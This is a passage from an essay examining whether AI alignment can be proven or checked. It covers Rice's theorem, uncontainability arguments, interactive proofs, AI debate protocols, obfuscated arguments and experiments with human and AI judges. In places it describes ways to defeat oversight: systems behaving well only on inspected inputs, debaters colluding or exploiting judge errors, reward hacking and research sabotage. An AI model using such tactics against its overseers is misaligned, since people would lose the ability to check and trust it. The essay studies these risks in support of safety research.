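The imagined calculation predicts what the bomb will do. In the comments on the post, Jeffs describes a different goal, which is to prove that nobody can *guarantee* alignment at every level of intelligence. That proof would not predict what any particular system will do. Companies similarly hire administrators without being able to guarantee that they will leave the backups alone.

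Another commenter, Shankar Sivarajan, listed four claims that people might have in mind:

1. No aligned system can exist.
2. No provably aligned system can exist.
3. No general algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary system is aligned.
4. An unaligned system can exist.

Sivarajan thinks that aligned, provably aligned and unaligned systems are all obviously possible. The remaining claim is about a general algorithm, and Sivarajan finds it absurd to compare that claim's consequences to an atomic bomb's.

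"Obviously" is too strong a word for the claim about provably aligned AGI, since nobody has yet written down what one would have to prove. Yair Halberstadt argued that aligned superintelligence, at least, must be possible, because one could simulate the most intelligent and moral people at 10,000 times normal speed. Jeffs replied that greater power brings new temptations, so the same people might fail at 20,000 times normal speed. But Sivarajan is right that the four claims differ greatly in strength, and the best-known theorems support only the claim about a general algorithm.

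### Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. The proof uses the supposed solver to build a program that the solver cannot judge correctly, as Panigrahy and Sharan do with their awkward program.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost everything you might want to know about a program's behaviour. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not on how the code is written. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem is that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. If we count commands as outputs, "never deletes a backup without approval" is a non-trivial semantic property.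 "Has fewer than 100 lines of code" is not semantic, and a computer can easily check it.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof. Applied to the backups, it starts with any program *X* and any input, and builds an agent that does two things:

1. It runs *X* on the input, without sending any commands.
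2. If *X* stops, it deletes a backup without approval.

This agent is safe if and only if *X* never stops. A checker that could classify every agent correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Now suppose that *X* searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops if it finds one. A computer can run this search because the hypothesis can be restated as an inequality to test for each whole number in turn. The agent is safe if and only if the hypothesis is true. Before November 2026 nobody knew how to prove this agent safe, but the machine-checked proof of the hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude now shows that it is safe. Rice's theorem is compatible with both situations because it rules out only a method that decides for every agent whether it is safe.

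### From Rice's theorem to unverifiable AGI

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no AI system can be both fully general and verifiably safe for good. The argument has five main steps:

1. A genuine AGI can carry out any computation, given enough memory, and can rewrite itself without restriction.
2. Safety is a semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for all such systems.
3. It doesn't help that real computers are finite. A checker could in principle examine every state of one fixed machine, but in the worst case this would take impossibly long. To cover all finite machines at once, it would run into a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide which formal statements are true of every finite structure.
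4. If the effect of an update depends only on a system's behaviour, then "the next update will preserve this system's safety" is a semantic property too, and Rice's theorem applies again.
5. A second AI system that could fully audit the first would itself have to be an AGI, so it would need its own auditor, and so on without end.

Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

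The theorems behind this argument are solid, but its conclusion doesn't follow from them. Rice's theorem implies that no checker is right about every agent. Showing that AGI is unverifiable would require the stronger claim that no AGI can be proven safe. As Dweomite points out in a comment on Jeffs's post, nobody needs a test that works on all possible AI systems, because one aligned system would be enough. Programmers can work despite the halting problem because such questions are easy to answer for nearly all useful software.

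An AI system can be safe even if its safety can't be proved within a given formal theory. For example, an agent might search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and delete a backup if it finds one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the agent is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove that the agent is safe. A stronger theory such as set theory can, and no company has to build that agent anyway.

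The step about self-modification has the same gap. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem covers update rules that make at least one safe program unsafe and under which a program that never answers stays unsafe. Suppose "safe" means always giving an answer, and the update rule works as follows. If a program answers 0 to the input 0, the updated program answers 1 to everything. If it answers 1, the updated program answers 0 to everything. In all other cases, the updated program never answers. This rule makes a program that always answers 2 unsafe, so the theorem applies, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether the update will change its safety. But a system that starts by answering 0 to everything will switch between 0 and 1 with each update for ever, and it is easy to prove that it will always give an answer.

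Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a checker can be fooled indefinitely if it looks at only finitely many of a system's responses and approves whenever they are all correct. The system can behave well on the inspected inputs and badly on others. This is a good warning against relying on ten thousand clean simulations. Gumbau Mezquita further claims that any checker that finishes its work must be limited in this way, but this overlooks proofs. The induction about the backup system covers every possible sequence of commands in a few lines, and a small proof checker can verify it even if a far more capable system wrote it.

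Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a checker can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, that restricting the permitted updates can avoid the theorem about self-modification, and that no universal theorem can determine whether a particular deployed system will fail.

### The same theorem with the opposite lesson

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also start from Rice's theorem. They assume there is a *judge*, a function that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Even with a judge, no program can decide for every AI system whether all its outputs would be acceptable. But they point out that developers can combine a few components and operations already proved acceptable into infinitely many systems with the same guarantee. They conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture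 instead of trying to establish it afterwards for an arbitrary model.

Their simplest design runs the judge on every output. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a default that the judge accepts. This works for any model that always finishes its computation, regardless of its training. For example, if a model's output should be a probability, a final step that changes numbers below 0 to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1 guarantees a valid probability for every input.

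The guarantee can fail when developers put a language model in a loop to make an agent. The loop might never end, and a judge of single outputs doesn't assess the agent's behaviour as a whole. Melo and colleagues therefore want a system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps. They acknowledge that stopping doesn't make a system aligned, but only makes its alignment decidable in principle, and that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge. This is the familiar problem of specification, and the undecidability theorem doesn't make it easier or harder.

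Gumbau Mezquita objects to a later version of their work, arguing that checking one finite machine doesn't cover the machines it might turn itself into. This is a fair objection to a certificate for one version of a model. It is much weaker against an external filter that examines every output however the model changes, provided the model can't tamper with the filter.

Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which Jeffs recommends, draws on impossibility results from many fields. One, by the physicist David Wolpert, implies that there can't be an infallible, general-purpose control apparatus. As with Rice's theorem, the qualifiers matter, because a company could manage with a fallible apparatus that controls one kind of system. If no conclusive proof turns up, Yampolskiy allows for a weaker argument that aligning a powerful AGI is difficult. That claim is easier to defend, but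 it is not a theorem.

### The uncontainability argument

The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has spent years explaining Landry's work to AI safety researchers, argue for something stronger than undecidability. They hold that AGI would eventually cause human extinction whatever its builders did. Landry set out a version in a long comment on Jeffs's post, and Ellen defended it there and under another post, *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. One can reconstruct it like this:

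1. AGI is machinery that keeps learning and can do all the work needed to maintain itself, so it doesn't depend on people.
2. Its components vary. Variants become more common if their effects on the surroundings happen to help them persist and spread, even if nobody intended those effects.
3. The conditions that favour artificial components differ from those that people need. Hardware can tolerate temperatures and a lack of oxygen that would kill a person, for instance.
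4. To keep the machinery safe, a control system must detect, model, simulate, evaluate and correct its effects. The control system is less complex than the machinery and its surroundings, so some effects escape correction.
5. The effects that escape build up in the direction that selection favours.

Therefore, conditions on Earth eventually move outside the range people can survive. Ellen estimates that, in practice, this would happen within 500 years of AGI's introduction.

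The first premise defines AGI more narrowly than usual. The argument therefore doesn't apply to an agent that runs a company's servers but depends on people for chips and electricity. The second and third premises are plausible as tendencies, though designers might counteract them.

The claim that control is always incomplete is also plausible, but Landry's support for it is weak. Landry cites work by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin on programs that nobody can shorten, and infers that for nearly all programs, running them is the quickest way to find out what they do. But a program that nobody can shorten can still have predictable effects. For example, a program that prints a long random number may have no shorter version, but anyone can see that it won't delete a backup.

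The argument's biggest gap is the step from incomplete control to accumulating harm. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature within a degree or so without tracking individual molecules. In the exchange under the second post, the researcher Thomas Kwa asked why failures should build up until they become lethal. Kwa noted that semiconductor factories have plenty of failures, but people and automated systems detect and correct them before everyone at the factory dies. Ellen answered that factories and the economy that supplies them need living workers, which forces factories to be reasonably harmless to people. Self-sufficient machinery would not face that pressure. This is a good reason to expect one safeguard to disappear, but it doesn't show that deliberate control, the remaining safeguard, must fail.

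Kwa also cited Dan Hendrycks, who makes a similar argument about natural selection among AI systems but thinks people could counter the pressure by shaping the systems' motivations, constraining their actions, and creating institutions that reward cooperation. Kwa added that respected scientists since Malthus have often been wrong about evolution, and that an argument of this kind therefore can't justify 99% confidence.

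### The attempt to formalize it

Whether control is *sufficient* is a quantitative question, and Landry has worked with the researcher Anders Sandberg on a model that might answer it. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* traces the model to five conversations between them. They specified a control theory of AGI in the second, introduced a framework relating the control system, the AGI and the human environment through their inputs and outputs in the fourth, and arrived at "hashiness" in the fifth.

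The name comes from hash functions, which scramble data so that a tiny change in the input produces a completely different output. The model covers every sequence of outputs that the machinery could produce over time, some of which would eventually kill everyone. If the lethal sequences lie together in one region, a simple controller can avoid it. If they are mixed in with the harmless ones as finely as a hash function would mix them, a controller simpler than the machinery may be unable to tell which kind it is allowing. For the narrow harm of deleting backups through the command channel, the bad sequences are easy to separate because each contains an unapproved deletion command. For human extinction, nobody knows how finely the lethal sequences are mixed with the others. An impossibility proof would have to show that they are mixed finely enough, which logic alone couldn't establish.

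A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for volunteers, took up the model in early 2025. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* lists Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu as members, Ellen as project lead, Landry as supervisor and Sandberg as research lead. The reading list for the *Limits to Control Workshop*, held at the University of Louisville that June, included a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Kocoglu and Veron. A month later, *Limits to Control*, a page that Ellen edited, still described discovering and verifying impossibility theorems as an aim of the field.

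### Rejecting an argument and failing to understand it

Much of the dispute has been about whether Landry's argument deserves study. In the October 2024 exchange under *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, Kwa objected that the argument's supporters had presented informal reasoning as a proof and compared it to famous mathematics such as Gödel's theorem. Kwa said that understanding the argument to Landry's satisfaction would mean understanding a 517-page book of metaphysics, and that anyone claiming such a result is responsible for explaining it in a clear and standard way. Kwa also quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had read some of the material and thought that scientists would "probably consider this writing to be crankery".

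Ellen replied that nobody had claimed a *mathematical* proof. Landry had reasoned in a different formal notation, the comparisons with Gödel were a teaching device, and Ellen and Landry had since replaced the word "proof" with "formal reasoning". Ellen thought Christiano had misread one statement of the conclusion and then dismissed the whole project. Ellen asked critics to identify an unsound premise or a step that didn't follow. Kwa responded with the question about factories. Ellen answered it and later remarked that the answer had received no reply.

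Kwa's standard for publication is reasonable, and a busy reader may decline to study hundreds of pages that show warning signs. Ellen accepts that people without time to assess an argument may rely on such signs for now. But these readers haven't refuted the argument, and under Ballantyne's definition they aren't bound to accept it either, because they don't understand it.

The defenders can't treat every rejection as a misunderstanding. In asking about factories, Kwa challenged the argument's weakest step, which someone who had misunderstood the argument would have been unlikely to do. Agreement doesn't show understanding either, since a person who already expects AI to end in catastrophe may welcome Landry's conclusion without being able to explain which effects escape control or why they would accumulate.

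An examiner therefore has to check understanding and acceptance separately. For example, the examiner could ask a critic and a supporter why, on Landry's account, it matters that self-sufficient machinery has no human workers. Both should be able to answer, whatever they think of the conclusion. If they can't, the examiner learns little by asking whether they accept it.

### What an impossibility proof would need

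Ellen compares the argument to the CAP theorem, which computer scientists reportedly contested for some time before accepting. According to the theorem, a data store spread over several computers can't always be both consistent and available if the network between them may fail. Suppose a company keeps its records at two sites and the link between them breaks. Someone changes a record at the first site, and then someone else requests it at the second. The second site can either return the old record, which is inconsistent, or refuse to answer, which makes the record unavailable. Engineers have to accept the theorem because they agree on what the terms mean, already know that links break, and can check every step in a minute.

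The uncontainability argument doesn't yet have agreed definitions. Ellen proposed calling an AGI aligned if its continued existence doesn't eventually push conditions outside the range in which existing humans could survive. The commenter harfe objected that this definition isn't formal and misclassifies some AGIs. An AGI that caused a catastrophe and ceased to exist a year later could count as aligned, while one that made the Earth uninhabitable in a trillion years would not. Ellen largely agreed, and said the argument was about unavoidable extinction over centuries.

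Opponents must also hold the premises already or have strong independent reasons to accept them. Karl von Wendt, another commenter on Jeffs's post, imagined a chief executive telling a senator that one assumption of the proof doesn't apply to the company's AGI and that another is pure science fiction. Jeffs conceded the point and planned to work backwards from that conversation when revising the proposal. Even people who accept a theorem may disagree about its relevance. The commenter Sherrinford recalled that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain conditions, supply can equal demand in every market at once. Some people took the proof as support for competitive markets, while others dismissed such markets because the conditions were so unrealistic.

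The argument's steps are the easiest part to fix. If Landry and Sandberg could state the argument in the proof assistant Lean, its length and unfamiliar style would no longer matter much, and critics could concentrate on the definitions and premises.

The conclusion must also be strong enough to justify stopping. After the CAP theorem, engineers kept building data stores and chose which property to give up when a link fails. Dweomite doubts that proving certainty impossible would deter a developer who is 99.9% sure that a system is aligned. Dweomite adds that if the world already insisted on mathematical certainty before launch, campaigners would have mostly won without an impossibility theorem. To give that developer a reason to stop, the theorem would have to set a minimum risk, for instance by showing that any AGI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction.

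## Interactive proofs and debate

In the arguments discussed so far, the arguer wrote everything down and the reasoner checked it alone. A reasoner who can also ask randomly chosen questions can test claims far beyond its own abilities. Computer scientists have studied such exchanges, called *interactive proofs*, since the 1980s. The arguer, called the *prover*, may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The reasoner, called the *verifier*, has limited time but can make random choices.

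### How random questions expose a liar

*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) repeats a textbook example about a verifier who can't tell red from green. A prover tells her that her two wallets are different colours. She puts them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, a prover with normal sight is always right. If they are the same, the prover has to guess and is right half the time. A guessing prover has less than a one in a thousand chance of being right ten times in a row, so ten correct answers give the verifier good reason to believe in a difference she can't see.

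The standard mathematical version is about graphs, which are collections of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. A ring of six dots is not isomorphic to two separate triangles, though both have six dots and six lines. When graphs have thousands of dots, such differences can be very hard to find. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the relabelling, which the verifier then checks line by line. There is no known short written proof of the opposite claim that works for every pair. But as the lecture notes *permanent and interactive proofs* explain, a short conversation will do:

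1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random.
2. The verifier relabels its dots at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so a cheating prover can only guess, however intelligent it is. It passes each round with probability 1/2, and 20 independent rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. The procedure is *complete*, because an honest prover can always establish a true claim, and *sound*, because a false claim almost never passes.

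One in a million is the chance that a false claim would pass, not the chance that a claim that has passed is false. To calculate the second, the verifier needs a prior. Twenty correct answers are about a million times more likely if the graphs differ than if they don't, so a verifier who began with a probability of only 0.001 that they differ ends with about 0.999. Few safety tests give evidence that strong, and this test does so even though the verifier doesn't trust the source of the answers.

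Adi Shamir proved that a prover can use this method much more widely, to convince a verifier of the answer to any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The verifier's working time has the same kind of limit. Many of these problems would take the verifier longer than the age of the universe to solve alone.

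### Why the transcript may convince nobody else

Suppose the verifier shows an examiner the record of the conversation, with 20 shuffled graphs and 20 correct answers. Anyone could have forged that record, even if the graphs are isomorphic, by picking a graph, shuffling it and writing down which one it was. The examiner can't tell whether the verifier kept the choices secret or made them at random, so the record alone gives the examiner no reason to believe that the graphs aren't isomorphic, even though the conversation rationally convinced the verifier.

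Cryptographers design *zero-knowledge* proofs so that the verifier learns that a statement is true and nothing else, and therefore can't prove it to a third party. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* showed that if secure encryption exists, every statement with a short checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. A developer might want to use one to prove something about a model without revealing the model, but it would be less useful to a regulator who has to justify a decision to the public.

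The examiner can avoid this difficulty by asking the questions personally. Another way is to use a protocol in which the questions must be unpredictable but need not be secret, and any interactive proof can be converted into one. If the questions come from a public source of randomness that everyone trusts, an outsider can check the record afterwards. Ordinary safety tests have the same weakness as the forged transcript, because a record of ten thousand clean simulations means little to someone who suspects that the developer knew the tasks in advance.

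### Carlson's proposal

Carlson wants to use interactive proofs to establish that AGI is safe. The AGI would be the prover and people would be the verifier. Once people had verified one generation of AGI, it would verify the next, more powerful one, and so on. More rounds of questions would make the probability of successful deception arbitrarily low, for instance 1/2¹⁰⁰.

The proposal leaves the hardest parts open. According to Carlson, somebody would first have to find a property to prove (such as having the same values as people), a mathematical representation of that property, and an interactive proof that applies to the representation. One suggestion is to encode the rules of the AGI's control system as prime numbers, so that tests from number theory apply to them. But a test of the encoded rules would show at most that the rules have some property, and the AGI might not follow them.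 Nobody has yet stated the claim to which the odds of 1/2¹⁰⁰ would apply, because the field lacks a precise definition of safety, and Carlson concedes that this makes the proof across generations "weak".

People often recognise harm when they see it but can't write down a rule for it. Theorists represent such judgement as an *oracle*, a box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Shamir's theorem doesn't carry over to computations that consult an arbitrary oracle, because its proof requires a full mathematical description of the computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that researchers got around this by adding a second prover who argues against the first.

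### Debate between two AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to compete in a zero-sum game. Two systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system has said the most useful true things. Van Inwagen's ideal debate also has an opponent, but its audience has unlimited patience and the highest possible intelligence, whereas the judge in this game is the weakest participant.

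Suppose the question is whether the company should give its agent access to the servers. Alice says yes, and Bob says no because an old administrator account can delete backups without a code. Alice replies that the company disabled that account in March. Bob says that the command failed on one server and quotes the log line that records the failure. The judge only has to read that line. The debaters follow one path through the possible objections and replies instead of listing everything that bears on the question. If both play as well as possible, the outcome of that path shows which side would win on any other.

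Counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice claims 169. She must say how many are below 500 and how many are above, and since the true figures are 95 and 73, at least one of her counts is wrong. Bob points to a wrong count, Alice splits that range in two, and so on. After about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, which no computer could search one by one, the debate takes about a hundred rounds.

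Irving and colleagues proved that debates of this kind can settle every problem in PSPACE, given optimal play and a judge who can correctly check the final step in a reasonable time. Shamir's theorem covers the same class, but the debate result still holds when the judge's decisions come from an oracle.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs on questions within the judge's competence. Whether real debates favour the truth depends on a further claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others. The claim requires debaters of roughly equal ability, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't expose. It also requires the debaters to remain opponents. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that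 advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, though its own debate experiments assume that they don't.

The judge might also be unable to follow the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma on page 1729. After several exchanges, the two sides disagree only about whether one sentence follows from three others, and a careful judge might settle that without knowing every word. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and it should. The proof can't bind a judge who hasn't understood it. A much shorter argument might, as with the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This argument is that a capable opponent had every reason to find a flaw in the proof and couldn't. It is only as good as the premise that the opponent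 would have found a flaw if there were one.

Irving and colleagues' own experiment was much simpler. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two programs that could see the whole image then argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal pixels, and one of them had to lie. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. Accuracy was only 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance, so this requirement made a large difference. But the debaters could not lie about the pixels themselves, and most real arguments leave more room for lying.

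### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop one dishonest tactic after another. For example, some debaters used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the new rules let the opponent question a "copy" of the debater who had not heard the rest of the debate. But no rule change stopped dishonest debaters from building long arguments that both sides knew were wrong but in which neither could find the mistake.

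Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to anyone who could find its factors. Quick tests show that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor is much harder. Suppose a liar says it is prime, divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. To win, the honest debater has to pick a range that contains a factor, then pick the right part of that range, and continue until they find the factor. Anyone who could do this reliably could factor the number. In practice, the honest debater picks a range with no factor in it, the judge finds no error there, and the liar wins.

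Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. They were more worried by debates about physics problems, such as melting icebergs and a ball on a string, where they could build dishonest arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build such an argument, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues for the subclaim, says that it supports their answer, and repeats the process. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the false answer easy to defend.

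The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. Suppose an AI system argues that a software update will never delete a backup, and gives a separate reason for each of the update's 5,000 functions. Its opponent says there is probably a mistake somewhere but can't say where. The judge would hear the same exchange whether the update was dangerous or the opponent was bluffing. Random spot checks would almost always find nothing wrong in either case.

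This undermines the short argument that was supposed to bind the judge, because an opponent's silence is evidence only if the opponent could have found the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that this amount of computing could verify. They also point out that experts are often justifiably 90% confident in claims they could never support with a written argument that a layperson could check.

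### Two repairs

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a modest amount of computing, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially more. These debates avoid obfuscation by not narrowing the dispute step by step. However, debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which for the software update would mean complete documentation of all 5,000 functions.

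Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the zooming in but change Bob's job. Alice, the *prover*, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, now the *estimator*, says how probable each subclaim is and how those probabilities depend on each other, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer. Alice is rewarded in proportion to the size of Bob's error, but only if she is right about its direction.

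Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob acknowledges this and gives each subclaim a 0.9 probability of being true. Alice can do no better than choose at random, so she will probably choose a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again at the next stage, his estimate will be off by about 0.01. She gains almost nothing from an argument that would have won the original game, because she now needs to know where the flaw is.

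Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that limits what she can gain by lying and needs only moderately more computing than hers. The limit holds on average over the questions she receives, so she might still get away with a lie about a rare one. They also proved that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim that might come up and her argument is *stable*. Roughly, this means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number.

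One example is a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. The claim that most studies find it effective is stable, with ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. The argument that the backups are safe might be even more stable. If any one of three safeguards is enough to protect them, and all three work, the argument fails only if every safeguard fails, so ρ = 1. A chain of a thousand steps that must all be right has ρ = 1,000. If Alice has only fragile arguments like that, she will lose even when she is right, because the protocol can't distinguish her honest chain from an obfuscated one.

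Fragility also increases the computing Bob needs. If Alice repeatedly splits an argument of a million steps in half, and both halves are always needed, then ρ is 2, there are about 20 levels, and the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of only about one two-millionth. Bob has to keep a dishonest Alice's gains below that, and by the general bound his computing grows with the square of two million, which is far more work than checking all million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim large savings only for very stable arguments. They defend requiring stability as natural for human judgement, since people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being exactly right. That is sensible for safety arguments in general, but many correct mathematical proofs are long chains.

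The first version of the theorem, from June 2025, defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### One prover and an oracle

Chen and colleagues return to a single prover. They point out that debate assumes the two systems have equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful, assumptions that may not be realistic. But Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no interactive proof works for every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on all the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check every one. Chen and colleagues therefore look for special cases in which an interactive proof does work, and find two.

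The first is a *robust* computation, one whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose an AI system has written a contract with 10,000 passages, and the question is whether a lawyer would approve at least 90% of them. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the prover first commits to a full list of the lawyer's supposed verdicts, using a cryptographic seal that lets it reveal entries later but not change them. It then proves that the answer is yes if the list is right. The verifier checks randomly chosen entries by asking the real lawyer about those passages. If the result could change only when more than 1% of the verdicts are wrong, a cheating prover has to falsify more than 100 of them. Its chance of passing is at most about 13% with 200 random checks, and about one in 23,000 with 1,000.

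The backup claim isn't robust. If the agent sends 10,000 commands and one is an unapproved deletion, the claim is false, but a prover that lies about only that command has a 98% chance of passing 200 random checks. Claims that something will never happen are the worst case for spot checks. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy can make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against human error, but it doesn't help here. However many people answer per command, the prover has to falsify only half of the answers about one command, or one answer in 20,000.

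The other case requires an oracle whose answers follow a *low-degree polynomial*, a formula built from a limited number of multiplications and additions, but it doesn't require robustness. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If a prover has committed to a false polynomial, and the verifier compares it with the oracle at one random point from an astronomically large set, the two will almost certainly differ. One question to the oracle is therefore enough, provided the prover can't break the cryptography. Any database can be extended into such a polynomial, but the verifier must be able to get the polynomial's value at points that don't correspond to any record. Nobody has shown that human judgement has this form.

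In both cases the verifier also needs a description of the computation to be checked. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when people can't describe how to perform the task at all, the situation that most worries many safety researchers. They also leave open whether the protocols would work efficiently in practice.

### Experiments with judges

None of these theorems shows that actual judges reach the truth more often after hearing a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest tests with people, analysed the decisions of 507 judges. Each question paired a true statement with a false one about one of ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. In the basic debate condition, people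 chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

| What the human judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned one AI system that argued for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
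| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups, with confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Of the four changes, only the gains from reading a debate and from weighted voting were statistically significant. However, the judges who read a debate started below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only made them guess at random, their accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. Their final accuracy of 57.6% was better than guessing, but more than two in five answers were still wrong. More confident answers were more often right, but not often enough to rely on. When Carro and colleagues kept only the most confident 28% of answers after debates, a quarter of those were wrong.

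Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority of several judges might do better than one, and the voting results support this. But discussing the debate in groups did not make judges more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

AI judges did worse than their starting knowledge would suggest. When not told what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, possibly by chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop almost certainly too large to be chance. Carro and colleagues also formed panels of AI judges and instructed some members to hold mistaken beliefs. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came from panels in which two of the three members held correct beliefs, where accuracy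 fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Panels of seven drawn from different models improved with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the earlier point that agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence.

Earlier experiments, which Carro and colleagues review, also gave mixed results. Debate helped the judge when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that it then helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Two other studies from 2026 used debate to train models, as the original proposal intended. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that,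 compared with a standard method of training on AI feedback, debate reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model gets high scores without doing what its developers wanted.

Carro and colleagues used questions with known answers, which they needed in order to measure accuracy, and none of the questions was a safety claim about a particular AI system. Their debaters were assigned sides and had no training in debate. The results are therefore better evidence of how judges respond to short arguments than of how well a trained opponent would expose a false claim about next year's backups.

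Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describes how debate could support the claim that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company won't sabotage the research, for instance by producing false results. The argument needs four premises: training has made the agent good at debate, being good at debate means being mostly honest, the agent won't become much less honest in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. If a judge can be talked out of correct answers, as Gemma was, an agent could become good at debate without becoming honest. The last premise limits the argument to work where errors can be corrected, such as experiments that can be repeated, and excludes actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a company's backups.

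## Safety cases and arguments short of proof

Buhl's argument from debate is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. A developer usually writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides whether to go ahead. Safety cases emerged in industries such as energy and transport, where developers had traditionally shown safety by following design rules. As Buhl, Sett and colleagues recount in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question whether following rules made developers examine the safety of the whole system. Under the newer approach, reviewers treat a system as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

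### A safety case for the backups

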